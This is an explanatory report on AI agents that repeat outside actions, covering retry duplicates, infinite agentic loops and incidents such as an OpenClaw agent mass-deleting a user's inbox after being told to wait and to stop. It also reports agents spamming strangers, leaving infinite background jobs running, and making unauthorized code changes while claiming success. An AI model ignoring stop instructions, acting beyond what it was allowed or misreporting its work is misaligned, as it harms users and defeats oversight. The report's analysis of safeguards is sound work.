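# Real-world harm from AI agents that repeat external actions

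## How a repeated action reaches the outside world

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the task is complete or something stops the loop. People now connect these agents to mailboxes, code repositories, cloud accounts and payment services, so a repeated action can do more harm than a chatbot repeating a sentence. For example, an agent that repeats a bank transfer moves the money twice.

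Software was repeating actions unintentionally long before agents existed. Any program that sends requests over a network has to handle lost messages, and engineers found good remedies decades ago. Agents bring the problem back and add a model whose next step nobody can fully predict and which often decides when the work is done.

### The loop and its parts

A model cannot change anything outside itself on its own. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary of agent vocabulary, describes a model as taking in text and outputting text, with no loop and no memory between calls. When a model "uses" a tool, it only writes a structured request, known as a tool call. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool call, feeds the result back to the model and controls when the process stops.

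When an agent emails an invoice, a duplicate can arise at any hand-over between the model, the harness and the mail service. The model first writes a call to the mail tool with an address, a subject and a body. The harness passes the call to the mail service, which sends the message and returns an acknowledgement. The harness adds the acknowledgement to the conversation, and the model then writes either another call or a closing report.

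An agent's final report is unreliable evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a flight-booking agent's final statement that the flight is booked from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the agent books twice, it can still report one booking while the database holds two.

### Reads, writes and safe repeats

A tool call is a read if it only retrieves information, such as search results or a list of past charges, and a write if it changes something outside the agent. The lasting change is called a side effect. This term is a little misleading, since an agent usually calls a mail tool in order to produce its side effect, a message in someone's inbox.

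Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that they can reset to erase any side effects. For *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a sandbox with six simulated services, including billing, mail and software deployment. If an agent charges the same customer ten times there, a reset erases the charges.

Some writes tolerate repetition even outside a sandbox. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, calls a request idempotent if making it several times has the same intended effect on the server as making it once. Closing a support ticket is idempotent because a second attempt still leaves one closed ticket, whereas adding a comment twice leaves two comments. Deleting a file is also idempotent, but it can still be harmful because the first execution does all the damage.

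A harness cannot always tell which kind of tool it is calling. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or in contact with outside parties. By default, a tool without labels is treated as a potentially destructive write that is unsafe to repeat. These defaults are sensible, but according to the protocol's own blog, many providers ship no labels and programs differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. The labels are also only hints. If a harness retries a failed call because the tool was wrongly labeled idempotent, the retry can duplicate the action.

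### Duplicates, runaways and repetition on purpose

An agent that correctly sends one invoice to each of 200 customers makes 200 nearly identical tool calls, so the number of calls is a poor measure of mistaken repetition. Li compares how often each required effect occurred with how often the task called for it, and counts any excess as a duplicate. If customer 12 receives two invoices and everyone else receives one, the agent has sent 201 emails, one of them a duplicate. If customer 13 is also missed, the total is 200, but the agent has made two mistakes. Li also counts excess actions that the agent later reverses, such as a double charge that is refunded, because the effect still occurred.

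A duplicate here means one or a few extra executions of an action, usually after an unclear failure. The agent then moves on and finishes the task. Runaway repetition continues until something outside the agent stops it, such as a person, an empty account or a bound. A bound is a fixed limit on turns, retries, time or money that ends the loop whatever the model does.

Runaway repetition and duplicate emails need different remedies. A limit of 50 emails per run would contain a runaway, but it would also interrupt a legitimate job of sending 200 invoices, and it wouldn't stop a customer from receiving the same invoice twice.

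### Four routes to an unwanted repeat

**Retrying after an ambiguous outcome.** An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $40, and the request times out. The charge went through but the reply was lost, so the agent's retry charges the customer another $40.

The difficulty is that a timeout looks the same in at least three situations. The service may never have executed the request, it may have executed it and lost the reply, or the request may still be on its way. Li makes these cases indistinguishable to the agent at the moment of the timeout. A read-back, meaning a query after the write to see whether it took effect, settles the first two cases if the service's records are up to date. It fails in the third: the agent looks, finds no charge, sends the request again, and then the original arrives. Stale records cause the same trouble. In Li's simulated mail service, a sent message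 takes 120 seconds to show up in a search, so an agent that checks after ten seconds will find nothing. Doing nothing is no safe answer either, because if the request never arrived the customer goes unbilled. (One remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier by which the service recognises a repeat.)

A harness can repeat an action that the model called only once. For example, it might forward an email, get no response for ten seconds, and forward it again because of a default retry setting. The recipient then has two emails, but the model receives only one success message.

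Li reproduces this with a layer that retries timeouts and server errors up to three times, imitating common defaults. The network can also repeat an action, because some message systems guarantee delivery at least once and occasionally deliver twice to meet that guarantee. No error appears anywhere, so even a very careful model has nothing to react to.

In an older internet draft on retries, Nottingham quotes the HTTP standard of the time, which forbade intermediaries to repeat non-idempotent requests automatically and allowed other clients to do so only if they had some means of knowing that it was safe. Nottingham adds that some clients and intermediaries retried requests anyway, and inconsistently. A GitHub user, F7502, reported that the software library Resty retried every kind of web request, including a POST request (a type not guaranteed to be idempotent), and that this caused problems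 in the user's system. No agent was involved, but a harness built on such a library would behave the same way.

An agent can keep repeating an action when its loop has no effective limit. For example, an operator might tell an agent to post a status update to a team channel until a health check returns "ok". If a bug prevents the check from ever returning "ok", the agent could post all weekend.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a milder real case. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents with email, chat and file access. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to write a timestamp into a file and then watch the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, both infinite loops, and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what ten such files would mean, Ash correctly identified the problems as wasted resources and processes that are hard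 to kill later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

**An agent's output can become its input.** If an agent answers every message in a support mailbox, and its answers arrive in the same mailbox as new messages, it answers those too.

In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Flux mistook its own earlier messages on the chat service Discord for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. It realized its mistake after about six minutes. In another trial, a researcher told Flux and another agent, Ash, to reply to each other's posts and add a follow-up question. That conversation ran for at least nine days.

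The nine-day exchange was less serious than its length suggests. The researchers set up the relay on purpose, and the exchange used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers meter model use. A single test episode with one coding harness in Li's experiments used about 153,000. The researchers got the idea from an accident in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took Flux down. That accident is also a reason for caution, because a human user later turned out to have been prompting the agents every few messages.

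These routes also combine. A payment request that times out may still have gone through, so retrying it once can cause one extra charge. If the harness retries without a cap, it can keep adding charges until the account can't cover another.

### The infinite agentic loop

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of the missing bound, a flaw it calls an infinite agentic loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues built a program that searches the source code of agents for this flaw and confirmed it in 47 projects. The paper defines the loop as a structural failure in which a feedback path "repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound". A feedback path is any route by which the result of a step leads back to the same step. A state-growing action adds something that the next pass carries along, typically another entry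 in the message history. A longer definition in the paper lists what the path may trigger: model calls, tool calls, other agents or steps in a workflow.

The definition describes a fault in the code, so a program can contain an infinite agentic loop and still finish properly many times in a row. The loop doesn't have to write to any outside system. A loop that only calls the model repeatedly qualifies because the calls cost money. Runaway repetition of outside actions is the part of the problem in which the repeated path also contains a write, such as a database update or a new ticket. Hou and colleagues include both among the actions they consider.

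Hou and colleagues' main example is bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions calls a model and checks why the model stopped writing. If it stopped to request a tool, the function repeats the process. When the tool is a web search, the function also adds the request to the message history, so the model receives a longer conversation each time. The loop ends once the model stops requesting tools, but Hou and colleagues do not consider this a bound because the model's output controls it.

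Nearly every agent normally stops when the model decides to stop, but that exit doesn't count as a limit on the loop. A limit matters when the model has misread a result or keeps receiving the same unhelpful error, and in that state it may well request the tool again on pass 10 and on pass 100. A counter that ends the loop after 20 passes still works in that case, because it doesn't depend on the model's output. Exits that depend on a tool's result or on the state of a remote service can also fail to trigger, as with the health check that never returned "ok".

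Even a working counter can fail to stop repeated actions if it is attached to the wrong loop. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns per run, and an outer program reruns it until its work passes a quality check. Each run stays within ten turns, but nothing limits the number of runs. Common frameworks provide limits, but developers leave them out, switch them off or attach them to an inner loop, as in this example. Hou and colleagues advise developers to limit steps, retries and time rather than rely on the model to stop eventually.

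Even a well-placed limit only caps how many times an agent repeats an action. Using a payment tool twenty times can do far more harm than using a search tool twenty times.

### One loop, four tools

Suppose the same faulty loop runs with different tools. In each case, it makes the same call 300 times, with the same arguments, before someone notices and kills the process.

| Tool | Type of call | What remains after the process is killed |
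|---|---|---|
| Web search | Read | No change in any outside system; possibly a bill for the searches |
| File overwrite | Idempotent write | One file with the new text; the old text has been gone since the first pass |
| Email | Non-idempotent write | 300 messages in the recipient's inbox |
| Paid order | Non-idempotent write | 300 orders and 300 charges, perhaps with goods already on their way |

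The agent has the same fault in all four rows, and the model calls would cost about the same. The file is safe only because the loop overwrites it. If the tool appended text instead, the file would hold 300 copies.

Killing the process prevents further calls but doesn't reverse the earlier ones. The emails can't be unsent, and Li classes sending mail as irreversible. For the orders, someone has to request 299 cancellations or refunds, each of which is a new write that can also time out.

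Killing the agent's process may not end the repetition at once. A request already in flight can still complete, and Li built the simulated services to behave this way, so the last order may go through after the program that placed it has stopped. Anything the agent started outside its own process also survives. During the nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos*, Flux set up a scheduled job on its owner's server to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Ending the conversation would not have removed that job; someone would have had to know about it and delete it separately.

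## Message floods and mass deletion: two OpenClaw cases from early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger introduced in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. According to its project description, people run it on their own devices and talk to it through chat services they already use, such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. OpenClaw is the harness, meaning the software that connects a separate AI model to these services.

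OpenClaw's usefulness depends on how much access its owner gives it. Fortune (2026) reported that the project advertises, in the first sentence of its website, that the agent clears the user's inbox and sends emails. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a writer sent the agent some voice memos to transcribe, and it found transcription software on GitHub, installed it and saved the text to the writer's desktop. To do such work, the agent needs passwords and access keys. Krebs on Security (2026) relayed a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester who found that outsiders could read all of these from a badly configured installation and then pose as the owner to the owner's contacts. The same access means that the agent's mistakes with messages can go out under its owner's name, even when no attacker is involved.

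### Chris Boyd and the 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, installed OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 and had it send a news digest to his inbox at 5:30 every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. The agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts, according to a Bloomberg report republished in The Star as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

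Boyd called the software "half-baked" and dangerous, and wrote his own security patches for it. Steinberger replied that OpenClaw was unfinished, that it was meant for people who understood the risks, and that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines. Neither man gave a technical cause in the report, which also leaves out whether the messages were identical, how long the flood lasted and what ended it.

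Given the number, this was probably runaway repetition rather than a single duplicate. Public records don't establish which of the four routes the agent took, but OpenClaw's code and documentation make some more plausible than others.

The most plausible explanation is that the agent's output became its input. When someone iMessages their own number, the message can appear once as sent and once as received. If the harness treats the received copy as a new message, the model answers it and the loop begins. OpenClaw's developers certainly had to deal with such echoes. OpenClaw (2026) listed a stronger filter in the notes for version 2026.2.24, about three weeks after the Bloomberg story. The filter compares incoming iMessages with the identifiers of messages the agent has sent. Another fix, OpenClaw's *fix(imessage): dedupe reflected self-chat duplicates*, includes a test in which the program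 must discard an echoed message that comes back marked as not sent by the owner.

An echo in Boyd's conversation with himself would explain why he received so many messages, but not why his wife did, unless the agent was also treating her conversation as a source of instructions.

The messages to Boyd's contacts may have a separate explanation. In early February, OpenClaw's documentation said that, by default, any unknown person who messaged the agent over iMessage would receive a pairing code, which the owner could approve to let that person talk to the agent. If Boyd connected his own account and kept the default, friends who texted him could have received a code that meant nothing to them. Something similar happened to a user who wrote about it for Boxmining. His agent sent his girlfriend a pairing request each time she messaged him on WhatsApp, because he had forgotten to clean up an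 old configuration file. The harness sent her those requests because of its settings, not because of a mistake by the model.

A third possible cause is the heartbeat, a scheduled check in which OpenClaw wakes the agent without a message from the owner. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 list several fixes for it. One stops heartbeat messages from going to private chats, where they had become spam, and another stops a heartbeat from queuing behind a run already in progress and producing a second reply. Nobody has publicly tied any of these faults to Boyd's messages.

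Two limits in the harness would have contained the damage, whichever explanation is right. Boyd was the only person who needed the digest, so a list of permitted recipients containing only his address would have protected his wife and contacts. A cap of, say, ten messages a day would have protected Boyd as well, without interrupting the digest.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what their users intend. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and for weeks had it manage a small test inbox, where it behaved well. In February 2026 she switched it to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

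The agent began deleting emails. Yue posted screenshots on X on February 23, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his weblog with a description of the images. The agent had been running mail commands with short comments explaining each one. In one comment, it announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She told it not to do that at 6:01, and to stop at 6:02. The agent went on to a command with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW", which had no effect either, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

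#### How the instruction got lost

Yue's explanation is compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction to wait got lost in the process.

This would also explain why the problem didn't show up in her test inbox. A small inbox doesn't fill the model's context, so weeks of good behavior on it showed only that the agent followed an instruction that was still in its context, not what it would do after losing one.

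A lost instruction doesn't by itself explain why the agent started deleting, since an agent with no instruction might just as well do nothing. Tom's Hardware reported that Yue added the inbox while the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts. The summary may have said that the user wanted old mail cleared out, which would have fairly described most of that conversation and given the model good reason to continue. This is a guess, because Yue's screenshots don't include the summary. She could presumably have checked it, since OpenClaw keeps full transcripts that users can open.

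Other explanations are possible. Someone on X suggested that OpenClaw's standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed something. The agent's account also seems to contradict hers. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when she asked it afterwards about her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against compaction, because Yue had by then brought the instruction up again, and models readily agree with a user who accuses them of something. Compaction is still the most likely cause, but that conclusion depends on Yue's interpretation of what happened.

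TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent wrote itself a new rule after the incident. If the harness reloads that rule for each conversation, compaction can't remove it, but the rule still works only if the model follows it. A restriction on the account would have been safer. Google lets people give a program read-only access to their Gmail. With that access, the agent could have made all the suggestions Yue wanted, but any attempt to delete email would have failed.

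#### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw had an emergency stop that Yue could have used from her phone. The harness checked each incoming chat message against a short list and, if the message matched, ended the run without calling the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from about the time of Yue's post, shows that the list had until then contained the command /stop and the words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Capitalization didn't matter, but the whole message had to match, so "stop" followed by another word would not have ended the run.

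| Time | Yue's message | Would it match the old list? | Would it match from version 2026.2.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

So "stop" alone should have worked, assuming Yue's copy had the same list, but "STOP OPENCLAW" went to the agent as ordinary conversation. The developers first added the second and third of her phrases. At that stage, one of their tests still required the program to treat "do not do that" as a normal message, but they had added that phrase too by the release of version 2026.2.24. The code change doesn't mention Yue, but it would be an odd coincidence if the developers had come up with all three of her phrases independently.

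Longer lists help, but someone in a panic can still type a phrase that isn't on them, and the harness will then treat it as an ordinary message. OpenClaw's documentation from mid-2026 describes several modes for handling such messages. In two of them, the message waits until the current run is over, so a request to stop that run comes too late. In the present default, called "steer", the message reaches the model sooner. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness checks for new messages only after it has executed the tool calls the model requested. A tool call already under way continues to the end.

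The mode Yue was using isn't public, but even "steer" might not have helped her. The comment about looping until everything old was gone suggests that the agent had written a loop into a single command. If so, the harness would have treated the whole loop as one tool call, and her messages would have waited until it had emptied the inbox. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for a September version say that users on some connections can now correct the agent before the model finishes its response. That shortens the wait for the model, but not necessarily for a command that is already running.

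Killing the processes on the Mac mini worked because it ended the loop, the harness and the connection to the model at the same time, but she had to be close enough to run to the computer.

#### How many emails

Published counts of the emails Yue lost vary widely. TechBriefly reported more than 200. The OECD's incident monitor reported "hundreds" in an AI-generated summary titled *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*. IBTimes UK reported thousands in *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

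"Hundreds" is the best-supported figure, but it comes only from the agent's own apology when Yue confronted it. A count of the emails in the trash folder would confirm or correct it, but Yue doesn't seem to have published one. She may well have recovered most of the mail, because the comments in the agent's commands refer to trashing it, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

#### A loop that was getting somewhere

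Yue's agent repeated itself, but it was making progress. One search in her screenshots was for 20 emails from the inbox. Once the agent had trashed those, the same command would return the next 20, because trashed emails no longer appear in an inbox search. Ten such passes would account for the 200 emails that TechBriefly reported. Left alone, the agent would probably have stopped when it ran out of old mail, with the job done by its own measure.

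This makes the case different from both a duplicate and a true runaway. Nothing suggests that the agent deleted any email twice, and it wouldn't have mattered if it had, since deletion is idempotent. A loop detector triggered by the same call returning the same result would have missed the problem, because the emails were different on every pass. Idempotency keys wouldn't have helped either, because each deletion was a new action. A limit of 20 deletions per run would have saved most of the inbox, but Yue hadn't authorized any. Only a permission check made by something other than the model would have prevented all the deletions.

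### The AI Village emails

A few weeks before Boyd installed OpenClaw, agents in the AI Village annoyed a large number of people by email. The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies work together on a goal set by the organizers. From December 22 to 26, 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and teachers.

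AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organizers' page on that week, contains the original instruction and a day-by-day summary. A model wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. On the first day, an agent built on Claude Haiku sent 24 emails and one built on Claude Opus sent 11. The running tally of acts of kindness had reached 118 by Christmas Eve and reached 157 on Christmas Day. The Opus agent had discovered that it could get programmers' email addresses from the public records of their code changes, even when their profiles hid them.

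The volume of email came from the goal. The ten agents were told to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" within the week, and were advised to split up and work in parallel. The summary describes a stream of new recipients and doesn't mention anyone receiving the same email again because of an error. The agents also checked the Sent folder after sending, which helps prevent duplicates. There may still have been some, but they would have been a small part of the problem.

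The organizers weren't entirely to blame, because they had also told the agents that an act would count only if its recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. By Christmas Day the agents had one confirmed warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs, but they had kept counting the emails they sent. An agent that followed the full instruction would have noticed after the first day or two that its score was close to zero and tried something else.

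Some recipients objected to the emails. Rob Pike, a designer of the Go programming language, got one on Christmas Day, as Willison described, and responded with open fury. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied with the single word "Stop", and the programmer Dan Abramov asked the agents to tell the whole village that spamming people isn't kind. In a response to Willison quoted by Gizmodo, Adam Binksmith, one of the experiment's creators, later acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience". The organizers then banned the agents from emailing anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and the agents complied at once.

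The ban worked where Yue's messages had failed because it was still in the agents' context when they chose their next action. It also suited the problem better than a filter against repeated messages, which would have let nearly all of these emails through because each went to a different person and the wording varied.

### How email prevents endless replies

The Village agents were mostly writing to strangers who didn't write back. But if an agent and its correspondent both answer incoming mail automatically, they can keep replying to each other. If each takes a minute to reply, they will send 1,440 emails a day between them, without either program making an error.

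Email had this problem long before language models, because two people can both be on vacation with automatic replies switched on. In 2004 the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, issued RFC 3834, a set of recommendations by Keith Moore for programs that reply to mail. It breaks the loop in several places:

- An automatic reply should carry a hidden label, a header field named Auto-Submitted with the value "auto-replied". Programs should not reply automatically to mail with that label, or with any other value in the field except "no".
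- A program may send its automatic replies with an empty return address, and no program may automatically answer a message whose return address is empty.
- An out-of-office program should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days. The recommended default is seven.

The label works if one program applies it and the other respects it. The seven-day rule needs only one program to follow it. If a vacation responder does, the exchange ends after the responder's first notice, however badly the other program behaves.

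An agent that answers its owner's mail without asking is doing the job of an automatic responder, so these recommendations ought to apply to it. It is hard to establish whether agents follow them, and there seems to be no published survey, but the AI Village gives some indication that they often don't. Willison's screenshot shows an agent built on GPT-5.2 writing a thank-you email in Gmail's ordinary web page. That page offers no way to add an Auto-Submitted label, so another program would have had no technical sign that the email came from a machine. An agent that sends mail through a dedicated tool could add the label if the tool's developer had included support for it.

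The seven-day rule also needs adapting. It forbids sending the same notice twice, which works for a vacation responder because its notice never changes. An agent writes a new answer each time, so it could follow the wording of the rule and still reply to another agent all week. Limiting the number of automatic replies to any one person, whatever they contain, would restore the protection. The harness is best placed to enforce this limit because it can read the hidden labels and count earlier replies, whereas compaction may have removed any record of those replies from the model's context.

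## Repeated commits, comments and pull requests in code repositories

Email programs can break a loop by labeling their automatic replies, if the receiving program doesn't reply to labeled messages. Code-sharing platforms have more control because one company runs the whole system and decides which events can start a program. GitHub has a rule limiting these events that prevents many loops, but agents often use credentials that the rule doesn't cover.

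### Commits, pull requests and workflows

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit and then pushes it, or sends it, to the shared copy on the platform. The programmer proposes a change to the main version by opening a pull request, a page that shows the change and lets others comment on it before someone accepts it. An issue is a similar page for a bug report or a request. People who follow a project can get an email whenever something happens on these pages.

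A workflow is a list of commands that the platform runs automatically when a certain event occurs. Many projects have a workflow that tests the code after every push. Projects also use workflows to publish new versions, label new issues or call an agent.

### How a push can trigger itself

Suppose a workflow calls an agent after every push and asks it to keep a written summary of the code up to date.

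1. A programmer pushes a commit at 9:00.
2. The push starts the workflow, which calls the agent.
3. The agent updates the summary, adds the line "Last updated at 9:03" and pushes its own commit.
4. The agent's push starts the workflow again. The agent changes the time to 9:06 and pushes another commit.

At three minutes a pass, this produces 480 commits a day, and each pass costs money. The loop continues because the timestamp gives the agent something to commit every time. If the agent left the file alone when the code hadn't changed, the loop would end on the second pass. A model that rewords a sentence or two on each pass would also keep the loop going, and that is harder to predict from reading the workflow.

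A limit on turns per run wouldn't help, because the loop runs through the platform and every pass counts as a new run.

### GitHub's recursion rule

A workflow needs a credential, called a token, to change the repository, and GitHub gives each workflow a default one. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, events caused with the default token generally don't start new workflows. If the agent above pushed its first commit with this token, the commit would appear in the repository but wouldn't start another workflow.

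The rule has two exceptions. First, a workflow can use the default token to send a "dispatch" event, which starts a workflow, so an agent that ends by dispatching its own workflow can still loop. Second, when a workflow opens or updates a pull request with the default token, GitHub prepares the usual test runs but holds them until a person with write access approves them. RunsOn, a company that sells machines for running workflows, dates this second exception to June 2026. It is a sensible compromise because automated pull requests can now be tested, while a loop still can't get past the approval step without a person.

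The rule doesn't cover other credentials, such as personal access tokens, which act for a user's account, and GitHub App tokens, which act for a registered program. Events caused with either token start workflows as usual, and GitHub recommends these tokens to developers who want one workflow to start another. A developer might switch to a personal access token because the tests weren't running on the agent's commits, and unknowingly remove the protection against loops. An agent on a programmer's own computer typically pushes with the programmer's credentials, so the rule doesn't apply to it either.

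Developers can add their own check, such as skipping the workflow when the last push came from the agent's account. This works only if the agent has its own account.

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes further protections in its product for running agents inside workflows. These include timeouts, limits on what a run may write, and a queue that lets only one agent job run at a time for each AI engine. A loop could still continue through the queue if each run started after the previous one finished.

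### Two loops caused by permission checks

On January 15, 2026, a bot in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, kept adding and removing the same label on an issue until the page listed more than 4,600 events. Commenters in a Hacker News thread copied by frontpage found several other issues from the same day with the same problem. One commenter thought the loop had lasted less than 24 hours, which would mean an average of at least one event every 19 seconds.

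The bot had the same name as the agent, and some readers assumed that a model was reversing its own changes. The better explanation in the thread is that one ordinary workflow added the label and another removed it because its permission check wrongly treated the bot as unauthorized. The fix was apparently to correct that check. The bot was a GitHub App, so its label changes could start workflows, which would explain how the two kept triggering each other. Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes* describes another labeling workflow in the repository, but it runs every 15 minutes, or at most 96 times a day, which is far too few for this loop.

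A permission check also caused the largest flood. In *Thousands of comments created after removing AI user entitlement permissions*, Siddiqui reported about 8,000 comments in July 2026 on a server running OneDev, a code platform that people can host themselves. OneDev lets agents have user accounts and call on each other by name in comments. Siddiqui had switched off a setting that let the agents interact with everyone.

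The project's support account explained that when one agent mentioned another, OneDev refused the request by posting a comment in the second agent's name, saying the first wasn't entitled to interact with it. That comment mentioned the first agent, so OneDev checked permissions again, refused again and posted another comment. The models didn't have to write anything after the first mention. The comments continued until the server hung and Siddiqui rebooted it, but the report doesn't give the duration. Support advised disabling the agents' accounts before normal use resumed, and asked the developers to stop refusals from triggering new checks.

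In both cases, the permission check responded to a violation with a write that could trigger the next check. Recording the refusal in a log that no workflow reacts to would have ended each loop at once. These cases are not a reason to avoid permission checks, since one would have protected Summer Yue's inbox.

### Forty-five requests for a review

Bob is an agent that maintains code and publishes its own blog. In *Three Race Conditions and an Elegant Insight*, Bob (2026) describes posting the same comment 45 times on March 17, with 34 on one pull request and 11 on another. In the comment, Bob asked Greptile, an automated reviewer, to look at the code.

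A script ran every 30 minutes, counted the earlier review requests on each pull request and posted a new one if there were none. When the script made too many queries and GitHub temporarily refused them, the script recorded the missing count as zero and posted again. Bob changed the substitute value to 99 so that a failed count would prevent a comment. A pull request could then sometimes go without a review, but one is easy to request later.

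Eight more comments followed on another pull request. This time two of Bob's sessions had checked for an existing request at nearly the same moment, found none and each posted one. Bob's other post, *How I Debugged My Own Spam*, adds that a new comment on GitHub isn't immediately visible to other queries. Li's simulated mail service has the same kind of delay. Bob added a lock so that only one session could post at a time, but both sessions could still check before reaching the lock, and three more duplicates appeared. The next version also put the check inside the lock. Bob then found a second script that skipped all these protections.

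Bob's operator, Erik, suggested a simpler solution. Greptile already reviews every new pull request without being asked, so the first request was unnecessary. Bob now requests another review only when the last score was below the maximum and new commits have arrived since.

The numbers in this account are not quite consistent. At one comment per half hour, 34 comments would take about 17 hours, but Bob says the commenting lasted "a few hours". Two sessions colliding once would leave two comments, not eight. More sessions were probably running than Bob mentions. Because this is Bob's own account, the comments on the pull requests are the better record.

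### An agent that answered itself

A smaller case is the closest match to an agent's output becoming its input. *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?*, by Mercer, summarizes an August 7, 2026 bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Mercer is a pen name of the software vendor Aident, which promotes its own product in the article. A monitoring feature watched a pull request and passed new review comments to the agent. When the agent dealt with a comment and posted a reply, the monitor passed that reply back as new feedback. The user saw this four times in one session, across two pull requests.

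Claude Code posts through its user's GitHub account, so checking the author's name can't distinguish the agent's replies from the user's own comments. However, the replies end with a fixed line identifying them as automated. Mercer's workaround adds a rule to the agent's instruction file to ignore comments with that ending. This can prevent another reply, but only if the model follows the rule. A filter in the monitor would be more reliable, but the bug was still open at the time of the article.

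Repeated commits are less well documented than repeated comments. In October 2025, a user of GitLab, another code platform, reported in *Duo Agent gets into a loop creating commits and failing* that GitLab's agent kept asking for approval to commit a change to one file. Each time the user approved, the agent did something else and asked again. The approval step kept the loop from running faster than the user clicked. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, puts a fixed cap on its automatic bug fixer. The cap prompted dtr00 to complain in *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid pr* that the fixer had stopped partway through a pull request.

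There seems to be no public postmortem that gives a count of an agent's repeated commits or duplicate pull requests. GitHub's rule may have prevented some incidents. Developers may also delete the extra commits without reporting the incident.

### What a study of 547 incidents found

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched for coding-agent failures more systematically. They started with 19 systems and dropped six because their reported issues were mostly about the surrounding tools, such as interface bugs, rather than the models. The other 13 repositories had 16,586 issues. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, defined as unintended harm during ordinary use. The vote left 789 issues, of which human reviewers confirmed 547.

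Al Hasan and Biswas rated 176 of these as high severity and 150 as critical, together about 60 percent. High means severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and critical means immediate and irreversible. One of their examples of critical harm is an agent deleting more than 3,000 lines of working code, though this would be reversible if the developer had already committed the lines.

Only two of the 547 incidents fall under "execution looping", an endless cycle of failed tool calls. In the example, the agent was stuck on errors while reading files, which delayed the developer but caused no external changes. Another 14 incidents fall under "resource exhaustion", which also includes infinite loops, so a few of these may be looping cases too.

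The study has much more evidence of another failure to stop. Agents that couldn't complete a task often changed things without permission or claimed a success they hadn't achieved. In bug-fixing tasks alone, Al Hasan and Biswas counted 155 unauthorized modifications and 76 unsupported claims. They recommend that tools make an agent stop when it can't verify its work. This would also end loops in which the agent keeps trying to repair the same thing.

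The figure of two in 547 does not measure how often agents loop, because the study includes only reported failures, with no count of successful runs, and public complaints lean toward dramatic damage. The study's selection also makes it less likely to include loops like the label conflict and the OneDev flood, which both came from software around the agents. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded six systems because problems of that sort dominated those systems' reports.

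### What a revert can undo

Git, which records the history of most code repositories, makes unwanted commits fairly easy to undo. One new commit can restore the files to their earlier state, even after hundreds of commits by an agent. But that commit has to be pushed, and if the workflow that runs the agent on each push is still enabled, the push will restart the loop.

Comments are harder to clean up. Siddiqui wrote a script to delete the 8,000 comments, but OneDev added a notice to the page for each deletion, and the resulting notices, about 8,000 of them, were enough to crash Siddiqui's browser. A developer suggested deleting all of that day's entries from the issue history in the database, which would also erase the record of any legitimate changes.

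Nobody can unsend the notification emails. A commenter on the Gemini CLI loop estimated that ten subscribers would have received 46,000 emails in total, although another said that GitHub probably combines notifications.

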